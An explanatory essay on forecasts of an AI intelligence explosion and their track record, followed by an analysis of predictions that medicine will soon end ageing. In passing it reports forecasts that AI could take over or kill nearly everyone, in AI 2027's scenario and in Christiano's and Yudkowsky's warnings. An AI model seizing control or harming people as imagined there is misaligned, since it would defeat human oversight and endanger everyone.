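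The intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about on a blog in 2008 is the subject of a September 2026 paper addressed to governments, Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Its 22 co-authors include some of the most senior people in AI. Among them are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI; Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

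They define the explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They think AI will automate most AI research within a few years and that the evidence, though preliminary, suggests an explosion is possible. They cite estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If those returns held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

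However, Chan and colleagues are more careful than AI 2027 and give no date or probability for an explosion. They think the productivity gains from AI are still too small to start one, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent it. They also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument.

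The paper shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion is no longer confined to one community. It isn't a poll of scientists, though, and it doesn't show that the mainstream has adopted the rationalists' forecast. Some of its co-authors, including Tom Davidson, have worked on the intelligence explosion for years. Its discussion of how countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement cites the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, among other works.

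The heads of the leading companies reached short timelines earlier. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Clark went further in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. A fast takeoff depends on this step, but his forecast isn't quite a prediction of one, since the successor could be only slightly better.

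Other statements by executives are too vague to compare with other forecasts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September 2026 that the company's Astra model might mark the start of the age of AGI, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. He may have meant something like Cybernews's definition, which a fifth of researchers thought AI had already met. On the personal blog *2027*, therandomarchivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Brin was describing researchers and models working together, which is far from a loop that runs without people.

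Dario Amodei's statements are more informative because he asked for measures that would restrict his own company. In early 2025 he said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. In September 2026 he called for slower development and for outsiders to help evaluate models, and he later proposed legal speed limits. Insider.gr also reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down.

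Fear of AI doesn't separate the groups as clearly as it once did, either. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. But in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A third of the AI Impacts respondents wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, and a third wanted it to develop more slowly.

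Opinion within the rationalist community has moved towards earlier dates, including among people who used to argue against a sudden takeoff. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano warned after METR's November 2026 report that progress was about to become very rapid and that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and he said people should pause development. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's estimate. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility, and thought any sensible plan had to allow for it arriving later.

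## Whose AI forecasts have been more accurate so far?

AI has usually advanced faster than forecasters expected, so people who predicted rapid progress, including many rationalists, have tended to be more accurate than others. But nobody has scored rationalists as a group against other forecasters on the same questions. The best controlled comparisons are between AI experts and superforecasters, while the evidence about rationalists comes from a few well-known predictions, several of which failed.

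### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute published the forecasters' scores on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

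Four of the questions were about what AI would be able to do. This table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
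| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' forecasts made the full set of four outcomes about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did, if the outcomes are treated as independent. They were related, though, because language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised all three benchmark scores and probably helped with the olympiad too. A forecaster who missed that development would have been wrong on all four questions.

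The climate forecasts are another reason for caution. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. AI experts may have understood something that superforecasters missed, or experts in both fields may have been optimistic about their own subject, and AI happened to advance quickly.

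Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended each current trend, and even the group's combined forecast didn't clearly beat it. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities, so its success doesn't show that it would have worked for AI alone. The result therefore offers only limited support for the AI Futures Project, which starts its forecasts from straight-line trends.

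The institute had also hoped to learn whose views about human extinction deserved more trust. It compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the others, so neither rationalists nor sceptics can cite these results as evidence for their view of p(doom).

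Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran similar contests on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress. The superforecasters were furthest off and still underestimated it in the second year, by which time the machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. Many rationalists use Metaculus, but the crowd's forecast doesn't separate their predictions from those of its many other users.

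*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that the experts underestimated progress more than the forecasters did. The sentence it quotes from Steinhardt doesn't support this claim, because he was comparing forecasts with results, not experts with forecasters.

### Have forecasters learned from this?

LEAP's panelists seem to have made a similar mistake more recently. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

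The apparent leap of four years' progress in a few weeks rests on a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in the comments. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. If all the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain the jump, though it may have exaggerated it. One lucky result is also enough to settle the question, because later, lower scores don't count against it.

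The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also looked too low almost immediately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among members of the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

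METR had evaluated that model in March, so many panelists were unknowingly forecasting a level that AI had already reached. They may have misjudged what AI could already do as much as how much it would improve. Anyone outside the leading companies has this problem, because the best models are often several months old before the public sees how they performed.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Some of the rationalists' worst predictions came from their founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the early days of the Singularity Institute, he wrote that he had a "target date" for the Singularity rather than a projection. He wanted it to happen in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of bringing it about if someone gave him $100 million a year. The institute hoped to finish its work by about 2008.

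Nobody gave him the money, so the passing of 2005 didn't strictly prove him wrong. But AI companies have since spent many times that amount every year without producing a Singularity, so his estimate of how hard the problem was now looks far too optimistic.

Yudkowsky was in his early twenties at the time, and now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, didn't think his age excused him entirely. Garfinkel argued that most young people write something foolish, but very few found an organisation and devote years of their lives to it. Before he turned to AI, Yudkowsky had believed that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and Garfinkel found that prediction strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present one.

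A critic replied that anyone with original ideas will have a mixed record, and that people who haven't been wrong mostly never made a big claim. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. Both points seem right. Yudkowsky took the risk from AI seriously long before most researchers did. That is a good reason to listen to his arguments but not to accept his probability of extinction, since he has been very confident about dramatic outcomes before.

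### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky made a more accurate forecast than Christiano during their 2021 debate about takeoff. They each estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Christiano recorded the estimates in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* as 8% for himself and at least 16% for Yudkowsky. OpenAI and Google both reported gold-level results in July 2025, and a commenter on the post later wrote that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

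Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, but he also had thought it unlikely. A forecast of 50% would have scored better than either of theirs. One commenter had guessed 30%, and a play-money market on much the same question stood at 58% before a sceptic bet it down to 40%. Christiano's 8% was about the same as the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave some months later, with more information, and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

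Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, that person could have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (0.92 ÷ 0.84). One question is a small sample, and Christiano later stopped recommending this calculation as a rule because neither of them had thought about the olympiad for more than a few hours.

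### "What 2026 Looks Like"

The rationalists' most admired forecast is "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described each year from 2022 to 2026 in as much realistic detail as he could. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader divided his account of the first three years into 35 predictions and graded them.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Fully right |
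|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Only 44% of the essay's predictions for 2024 were fully right, so it became less reliable as it went on. That is still impressive for detailed claims made three years ahead about a fast-moving subject.

Kokotajlo expected some events later than they happened. He thought the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would match people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. Scott Alexander acknowledged these errors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he otherwise praised Kokotajlo's essay lavishly. He also noted that the rise in AI-generated propaganda Kokotajlo predicted never came.

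It is harder to tell how much skill the 19 correct predictions required, because the grader counted obvious and surprising predictions equally. Predicting in 2021 that language models would keep getting bigger, for example, wouldn't deserve much credit. Kokotajlo was writing a story, so he didn't attach a probability to each event. A better test would compare his predictions with those of other well-informed people in 2021, but hardly anyone else wrote down so many.

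### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. Jamie Harris asked Claude to check the essay's main claims for *How did Leopold do* (March 2026). The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026) covers some of the technical claims.

| Aschenbrenner's prediction in 2024 | Position in spring 2026 |
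|---|---|
| Companies would spend vastly more on computing for AI | Spending was ahead of his forecast. |
| Algorithms would keep becoming more efficient | Progress was ahead of his forecast. |
| AI would master GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two | Right. The best score had risen from about 60% to 94%. |
| AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 | Behind. Claude's highest figure was $60 billion. |
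| Competition between the United States and China would intensify | Partly right. He didn't expect Chinese companies to innovate independently or open models to do so well. |
| AI would become a "drop-in" colleague by 2027 | Not yet, but the deadline hadn't passed. |
| The American government would start an AGI project in 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due. |
| AGI would arrive by 2027 | Not yet due. Harris thought it had become more credible over the previous six months. |

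Aschenbrenner did well on investment and benchmarks, where he could extend existing trends. The revenue gap also narrowed soon afterwards, since Anthropic alone had reportedly passed $65 billion by the end of July. His most serious error was about open models. He wanted companies to keep their algorithms secret to preserve America's lead, but the argument for secrecy is weaker if anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later.

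The grading isn't very solid. Harris wrote the prompts, but Claude did the analysis and another AI, Gemini, criticised it. After readers objected, Harris added a section on China and softened the wording on revenue. One commenter saw no evidence of an arms race, while another thought Aschenbrenner had done well given how specific his predictions were. When people disagree this much about what has already happened, a score for the whole essay mostly reflects the grader's choices.

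### Who gets remembered?

People still talk about "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it came true. If Kokotajlo had been badly wrong, few people would have graded it in 2025. If a thousand people each made five yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and anyone who looked only at those 31 would conclude that they were skilled forecasters. Rationalists have published thousands of predictions on blogs, forums and forecasting sites, so some were bound to look remarkable later.

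Luck alone would hardly produce Kokotajlo's 19 detailed hits out of 35, but his fame probably makes him look like a somewhat better forecaster than he is. One way to correct for this is to look at what he predicted after people had noticed him. AI 2027 is a fair example because readers knew about it before they knew how it would turn out. Events have moved somewhat more slowly than its scenario.

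Critics can select examples too. Garfinkel called his list of Yudkowsky's mistakes "cherry-picked" when he published it. He later said that he had used the first examples that came to mind, that they could easily be a biased sample, and that he hadn't wanted to spend the time on a full account. His examples show that Yudkowsky has made overconfident predictions, but not how often he has made them.

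In a fair test, rationalists, other AI researchers and superforecasters would all answer the same questions, chosen in advance, on the same day. They would give probabilities and agree on who would judge the answers. The organisers would score every forecast, including those that nobody remembered, and compare them all with a simple extension of the trend. They would also decide beforehand who counted as a rationalist, because people would otherwise be tempted to count only those whose forecasts proved accurate.

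*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away, with organisers tracking the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster separately. Readers would soon have results they could use to judge whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight.

Individuals can test their own forecasts in a similar way. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, such as mathematics and video games. The forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The forecasts would look too low if AI managed all ten tasks and too high if it managed none.

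Even so, ten predictions are too few to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. Someone whose "80%" predictions come true only 60% of the time would still get at least four of five such predictions right about a third of the time. Detecting that difference takes dozens of questions on different subjects, because a single surprise would decide most of the answers if the questions were closely related.

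### Does a good record on benchmarks support a fast takeoff?

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores so often that it makes sense to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner than they predict. This supports the rationalists' case for short timelines, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will then far surpass people within months, because nobody has yet seen a takeoff.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal at the olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and less on the slow, smooth growth of AI models.

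That deserves some weight, because he committed to the revision before he knew the result and it went against his own view. But the revision was a rough guess about one event. It is also less persuasive because AI had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before the gold, which looks more like steady improvement than a leap. Christiano also warned that the olympiad would be little help in judging whether progress is smooth where many companies are competing, since few had invested in proving theorems when he and Yudkowsky made their predictions.

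Some of the tournament's remaining questions will provide evidence about AI timelines when they resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, both groups will again have been much too cautious, but his answer won't show how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a bet that would directly test their takeoff predictions. Yudkowsky doubted that the world economy would double within any four-year period before the world ended, whereas Christiano expected it to. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but thought Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, which would leave him very little time to spend the money.

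## Who predicts an imminent end to ageing, and does the evidence support it?

The prediction that medicine will soon end death from old age comes mainly from longevity futurists, above all Ray Kurzweil and the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey. Dario Amodei has made a more guarded prediction that depends on AI. Rationalists take the idea seriously but rarely predict when it might happen, and the founders of e/acc barely discuss it.

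The evidence doesn't support predictions that ageing will end in the next decade. A person's risk of dying rises by about 10% with each year of age, so death rates would have to fall by about 10% every year to cancel that out. They have never fallen nearly that fast for long.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil told an audience at the 2024 South by Southwest festival that medicine would reach longevity escape velocity by 2029. From then on, he said, "diligent" people would get back at least a year of life expectancy for each year they lived. When asked whether anyone in the room would live for 500 years, he answered, "Absolutely." Both remarks appear in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter that shares its title with an essay by Amodei.

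By 2026 Kurzweil's predicted date had moved to around 2032, when he will be 84, according to Ynetnews. This may not conflict with his earlier date, which applied only to people who look after themselves. But the predicted wait had grown from five years in 2024 to six in 2026.

Ray Kurzweil claims that ageing will stop being an unavoidable cause of death. People would still die from accidents, violence and infections, and he doesn't claim that everyone would look 25. He bases his prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people make the next. As AI takes over drug screening and cell simulation, he expects biology to advance as quickly as computing has. Critics reply that faster chips don't simplify the interactions between genes, cells, hormones and the immune system.

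Kurzweil's record on computing is good. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 1999 he predicted that drones would be common in war by 2009. In 2010 he graded himself 86% accurate, though some independent graders gave him much lower scores.

His record on ageing is worse. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40. He turned 76 in 2024, and no such treatment existed. His successful predictions about computers are therefore weak support for the dates he gives for medical advances, which assume that biology will start to behave like computing.

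If he dies too soon, he wants future machines to scan his frozen body and his belongings and bring back a version of him. He hopes to recreate his father in a similar way, from DNA, other people's memories and 50 boxes of papers.

### De Grey's escape velocity

In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet pack. A weak jet only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the wearer upwards. He sorted the damage that accumulates in the body into seven categories and proposed repairing it instead of only slowing its build-up.

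He argues that the first treatments needn't be very good. If they added 30% to healthy life, the first patients would gain about 20 years, and researchers could use that time to develop better treatments. The patients would then live long enough to receive those, and the process would repeat.

De Grey thought that people who were already frail when the first treatments arrived would probably live only 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while people a little younger would never become frail. He concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

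His dates were more cautious than that conclusion suggests. He wrote that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100, which means between 2029 and 2104. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is at the start of that range.

De Grey was bolder about mice. He thought that with about $100 million a year, researchers had a high probability of learning within ten years how to triple the remaining lifespan of mice that were already two-thirds of the way through life. A mouse that would normally live for three years would start treatment at two and live to five. The ten years passed without such a result, but de Grey never had that much funding, so the forecast failed without strictly being refuted. The same is true of Yudkowsky's target of a Singularity in 2005.

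Other researchers have made the same kind of mistake. In the 1990s, after a single mutation doubled the lifespan of a tiny worm, the biologists Gordon Lithgow and Simon Melov wrote predictions on a napkin. Lithgow thought that mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Melov thought they would more than double. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) quotes Melov as saying that the five- to ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

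The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis still uses that horizon. In December 2024 he told doctors and scientists that the wish for limitless life would start to come true in the coming decade. He has also set up a prize of up to $81 million for a treatment that makes people's muscles, brains and immune systems 20 years younger by 2030. A winning treatment would lead to escape velocity only if better ones kept following it.

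### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guessed that "powerful AI", if it is built, would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He used the term for millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can design experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out.

He listed a doubling of the human lifespan, to 150, among the possible results. After that, he thought, medicine might reach escape velocity and let most people alive today live as long as they wanted, though there was "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. If it came in 2026, people would have everything on his list by some time between 2031 and 2036.

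Amodei repeated the idea at Davos in January 2025, calling a doubling of lifespan "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Friend describes how Diamandis promptly began quoting Amodei's speculation as confirmation that much longer lives were near. But Amodei was guessing about what might follow a certain kind of AI, and he didn't know when that AI would arrive.

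### What do rationalists and accelerationists expect?

Yudkowsky advocates cryonics, but he expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless people stop building it. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, about when Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity. In the other, people get cures for many diseases, which is still far from an end to ageing. Scott Alexander hopes that people will have conquered ageing by 2100 in the world of *Plan A*, where governments have handled AI well for decades.

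In LessWrong's surveys, ordinary members estimate the probability that an average person frozen today will one day be restored to life, assuming that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The pseudonymous researcher Gwern, in *LessWrong and cryonics*, combined the surveys from 2009 to 2014 and found a median of 10%. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and a quarter were 30% or higher. Younger people were more hopeful in 2014, when the median was 12% for those under 26 and 7% for those over 26, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*.

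The assumption about catastrophe matters a lot in a community that worries about AI. Someone who thinks cryonics has a 10% chance of working if civilisation survives, and that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving, gives cryonics a 5% chance overall.

The 2013 survey produced an odd result.

| | Newcomers | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate that cryonics will work | 21% | 15% |
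| Had signed up for cryonics | 0% | 13% |
| Rejected the idea of signing up | 48% | 25% |

Experienced members were less hopeful but much more likely to sign up. Alexander, who ran the survey, suggested that they had become more willing to take a bet with poor odds if the prize was large enough. On this view, signing up doesn't show that a person expects to be revived.

Among experienced members, though, those who had signed up for cryonics gave it a 26% chance on average and the rest gave it 12%, so those who signed up did tend to be more hopeful. Experienced members may also have been keener transhumanists from the start. The difference between 21% and 15% was only marginally significant, so some of it may have been due to chance.

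Later surveys produced similar estimates. In *2022 Survey Results*, the median was again 10%, and five of the 172 people who answered had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. *Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with*, a post about the 2023 survey, reports a median of 5% among people uninterested in cryonics, 10% among those considering it and 17.5% among those who had signed up. The median was highest, at 30%, among people who wanted to sign up but kept putting it off.

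Readers of Alexander's blog were more pessimistic in 2021, when their median estimate of the chance of revival was 1% (synopticz, *ACX 2021 survey*). They gave a 5% chance that an organisation would keep a body preserved for 200 years or until revival, whichever came first. Someone who held both views would give revival a 20% chance if the body stayed preserved, so she would doubt the organisation more than the science.

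The LessWrong surveys also ask how likely it is that anyone alive today will live to 1,000. In 2022 the median answer was 25%, with a quarter of respondents at 4.5% or below and a quarter at 65% or above. In 2023 the median was 20%. Most people outside the community would probably find these figures surprisingly high.

But a 25% chance that at least one of eight billion people will live to 1,000 is very different from a forecast that ageing will end soon. A baby born in 2022 won't turn 80 until 2102, so she could reach 1,000 even if the first effective treatments took most of a century to arrive. The typical respondent thought it possible but unlikely that anyone alive would live that long. Only 156 people answered the question, all of them volunteers.

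The founders of e/acc don't forecast a cure for ageing, which is unsurprising given their aims. They want intelligence to move into machines because they think it can't otherwise spread to the stars, and a cure for ageing would do little to bring that about. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life and liken a strict focus on transhumanism to the old belief that the universe revolves around the Earth.

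### How fast would death rates have to fall?

De Grey's condition for escape velocity follows from how the risk of death changes with age. In the age range where most people die, each extra year raises the risk by about 10%. If a 70-year-old has a 2% chance of dying within a year, a 71-year-old has a 2.2% chance. But if medicine cuts the death rate at every age by 10% during that year, the 70-year-old's risk when she turns 71 is 2.2% × 0.9, or 1.98%, about the same as it was at 70.

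This table shows her yearly risk as she ages, for different rates of medical progress.

| Yearly fall in death rates | At 70 | At 80 | At 90 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5.2% | 13.5% | 34.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A steady fall in death rates of 2% a year would be a great achievement and would nearly halve her risk of dying at 100, but she would still age and die. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. Escape velocity requires death rates from all causes together to fall five times as fast, for as long as anyone wants to stay alive.

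If a person's yearly risk of death stays constant, their average remaining life in years is 1 divided by that risk, so they can expect a very long life only if the risk is also low.

| Constant yearly risk of death | Average remaining life | Chance of living 500 more years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | practically none |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 61% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 95% |

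A 5% annual risk of death is typical of someone a little over 80. If Kurzweil reached escape velocity at that age and medicine only kept his risk at that level, he could expect to live about 20 more years. To live for centuries, he would need treatments that made him biologically much younger.

The 0.1% row corresponds roughly to an American's annual risk of death in their late twenties. If that risk never changed, people would live for another 1,000 years on average, but half would die within about 700 years and only 37% would live the full 1,000.

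### Two kinds of life expectancy

Escape velocity and the rise in national life expectancy measure different things, though people often compare them. American period life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, to 79, or about 0.17 years per year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. This does not mean that medicine has reached 17% of escape velocity and only needs to go six times as fast.

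Escape velocity concerns how many years a real person has left as she gets older. A country can raise period life expectancy at birth by saving babies, without extending the lives of its 70-year-olds.

People could also have what escape velocity is supposed to provide without any rise in period life expectancy. If everyone faced a constant 0.1% risk of dying each year, at every age, period life expectancy would stay at 1,000 years, but nobody's remaining life expectancy would fall as they got older.

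Even without medical progress, a person's remaining life expectancy also falls by less than a year for each year she lives, because she has survived that year's risks. At the death rates in the first row of the earlier table, a 70-year-old can expect about 15.3 more years and a 71-year-old about 14.6. Medicine would have to add about 0.7 years, rather than a full year, to keep her remaining life expectancy from falling between those ages.

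### Why do demographers expect smaller gains?

Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health, has studied life expectancy for decades. In October 2024 he and his colleagues published "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" in *Nature Aging*, which examined data from 1990 to 2019 for the countries where people live longest. *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, explains that average life expectancy had risen but maximum lifespan had not.

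Gains in life expectancy had also slowed. Olshansky and his colleagues thought that at most 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to survive to 100, according to *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a summary in the German medical magazine sportärztezeitung.

Olshansky told TIME that clean water, vaccines, better drugs and surgery were approaching the limit of how much they could extend life. Saving a newborn may add 80 years to a life, but saving an 85-year-old from a heart attack may add five, because the patient will soon die of something else. Rich countries have already prevented most early deaths, so they can't repeat the large gains that came from saving the young.

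The 10% rule shows how hard further gains are. If doctors halved the death rate at every age, people would face the risks that people about seven years younger face today, so life expectancy would rise by only about seven years. To raise it from 79 to 150 this way, doctors would have to cut death rates by a factor of about 870.

Slowing ageing itself would extend life far more. In a hypothetical group of 30-year-olds whose yearly risk of death is 0.05% and rises by 10% a year, half would live past about 81. A treatment that halved their risk at every age would raise that age to about 88. A treatment that instead halved the speed at which the risk rises, from 10% to 5% a year, would raise it to about 117.

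Olshansky's team concludes that radical life extension is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing, which he says it can't yet do. De Grey and Kurzweil also think ordinary medicine won't be enough, so they disagree with demographers mostly about whether treatments for ageing will arrive and work.

Nobody knows whether human lifespan has a fixed limit. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, a 2022 review, cites a study that put the limit between 120 and 150 even under ideal conditions, because beyond that age the body could no longer keep its internal conditions stable. If that is right, Amodei's *average* of 150 is at the top of the range for how long anyone could live.

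However, *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026) notes that longevity repeatedly exceeded the limits researchers proposed in the twentieth century, though it agrees that gains have slowed, especially in Western Europe. In the 1960s many experts thought that progress was nearly over because doctors had beaten most infectious diseases, but deaths from heart disease then fell sharply. Longevity is still increasing in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland, and better treatment of cancer and dementia could bring another rapid increase.

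Simple extrapolation also gives very different answers depending on which period's growth rate is used. According to *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings*, American life expectancy was growing by about 0.3% a year 50 years ago, but recently by only about 0.05% a year. Starting from 77, it would reach 100 in 87 years at the earlier rate and in more than 500 years at the recent rate.

### How close are treatments for ageing?

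Researchers have slowed ageing in animals in several ways. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) describes how silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Other scientists clear out senescent cells, which have stopped working properly and inflame the tissue around them. Others use partial reprogramming, which partly reverses an adult cell's development in the hope that it will behave like a younger cell.

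As of 2026 these methods are a long way from ending ageing in people. Ynetnews reports that most of the work is cell studies, animal experiments or preliminary human research, and that much of it targets particular diseases of old age. One reason is that the American drug regulator, as Friend notes, doesn't classify ageing as a disease.

More than 80% of treatments tested in animals fail in people, according to Friend, and mice don't have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's disease. Amodei mentions drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50%. If they did the same for people, the record human lifespan would rise from 122 years to between 152 and 183. But de Grey himself argued that treatments which imitate a low-calorie diet should give long-lived species a much smaller proportional gain, and he expected people to gain little more time than short-lived animals do. A rat that gains 50%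 on a three-year life lives an extra year and a half, so a person taking a drug of that kind might also gain only a year or two.

Treating one part of ageing can make another worse. Biohackers take the drug rapamycin partly because it holds back senescent cells, but the body also uses senescence to stop tumours. Eating much less has some of the same benefits but can shrink muscles. Reprogramming must rejuvenate a cell without taking it too far back, or the cell may lose its specialised function or become cancerous. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a specialist in cancer-cell biology, expresses doubt that any of the main proposals can give people open-ended lives without serious side effects.

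Clinical trials would take time even if a treatment worked. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. Suppose researchers test a drug for one year on 70-year-olds with a 2% yearly risk of death. To detect a 10% reduction in deaths by the usual standards, they need about 73,000 people in each group. If the drug halves deaths, they need only about 2,300 in each group.

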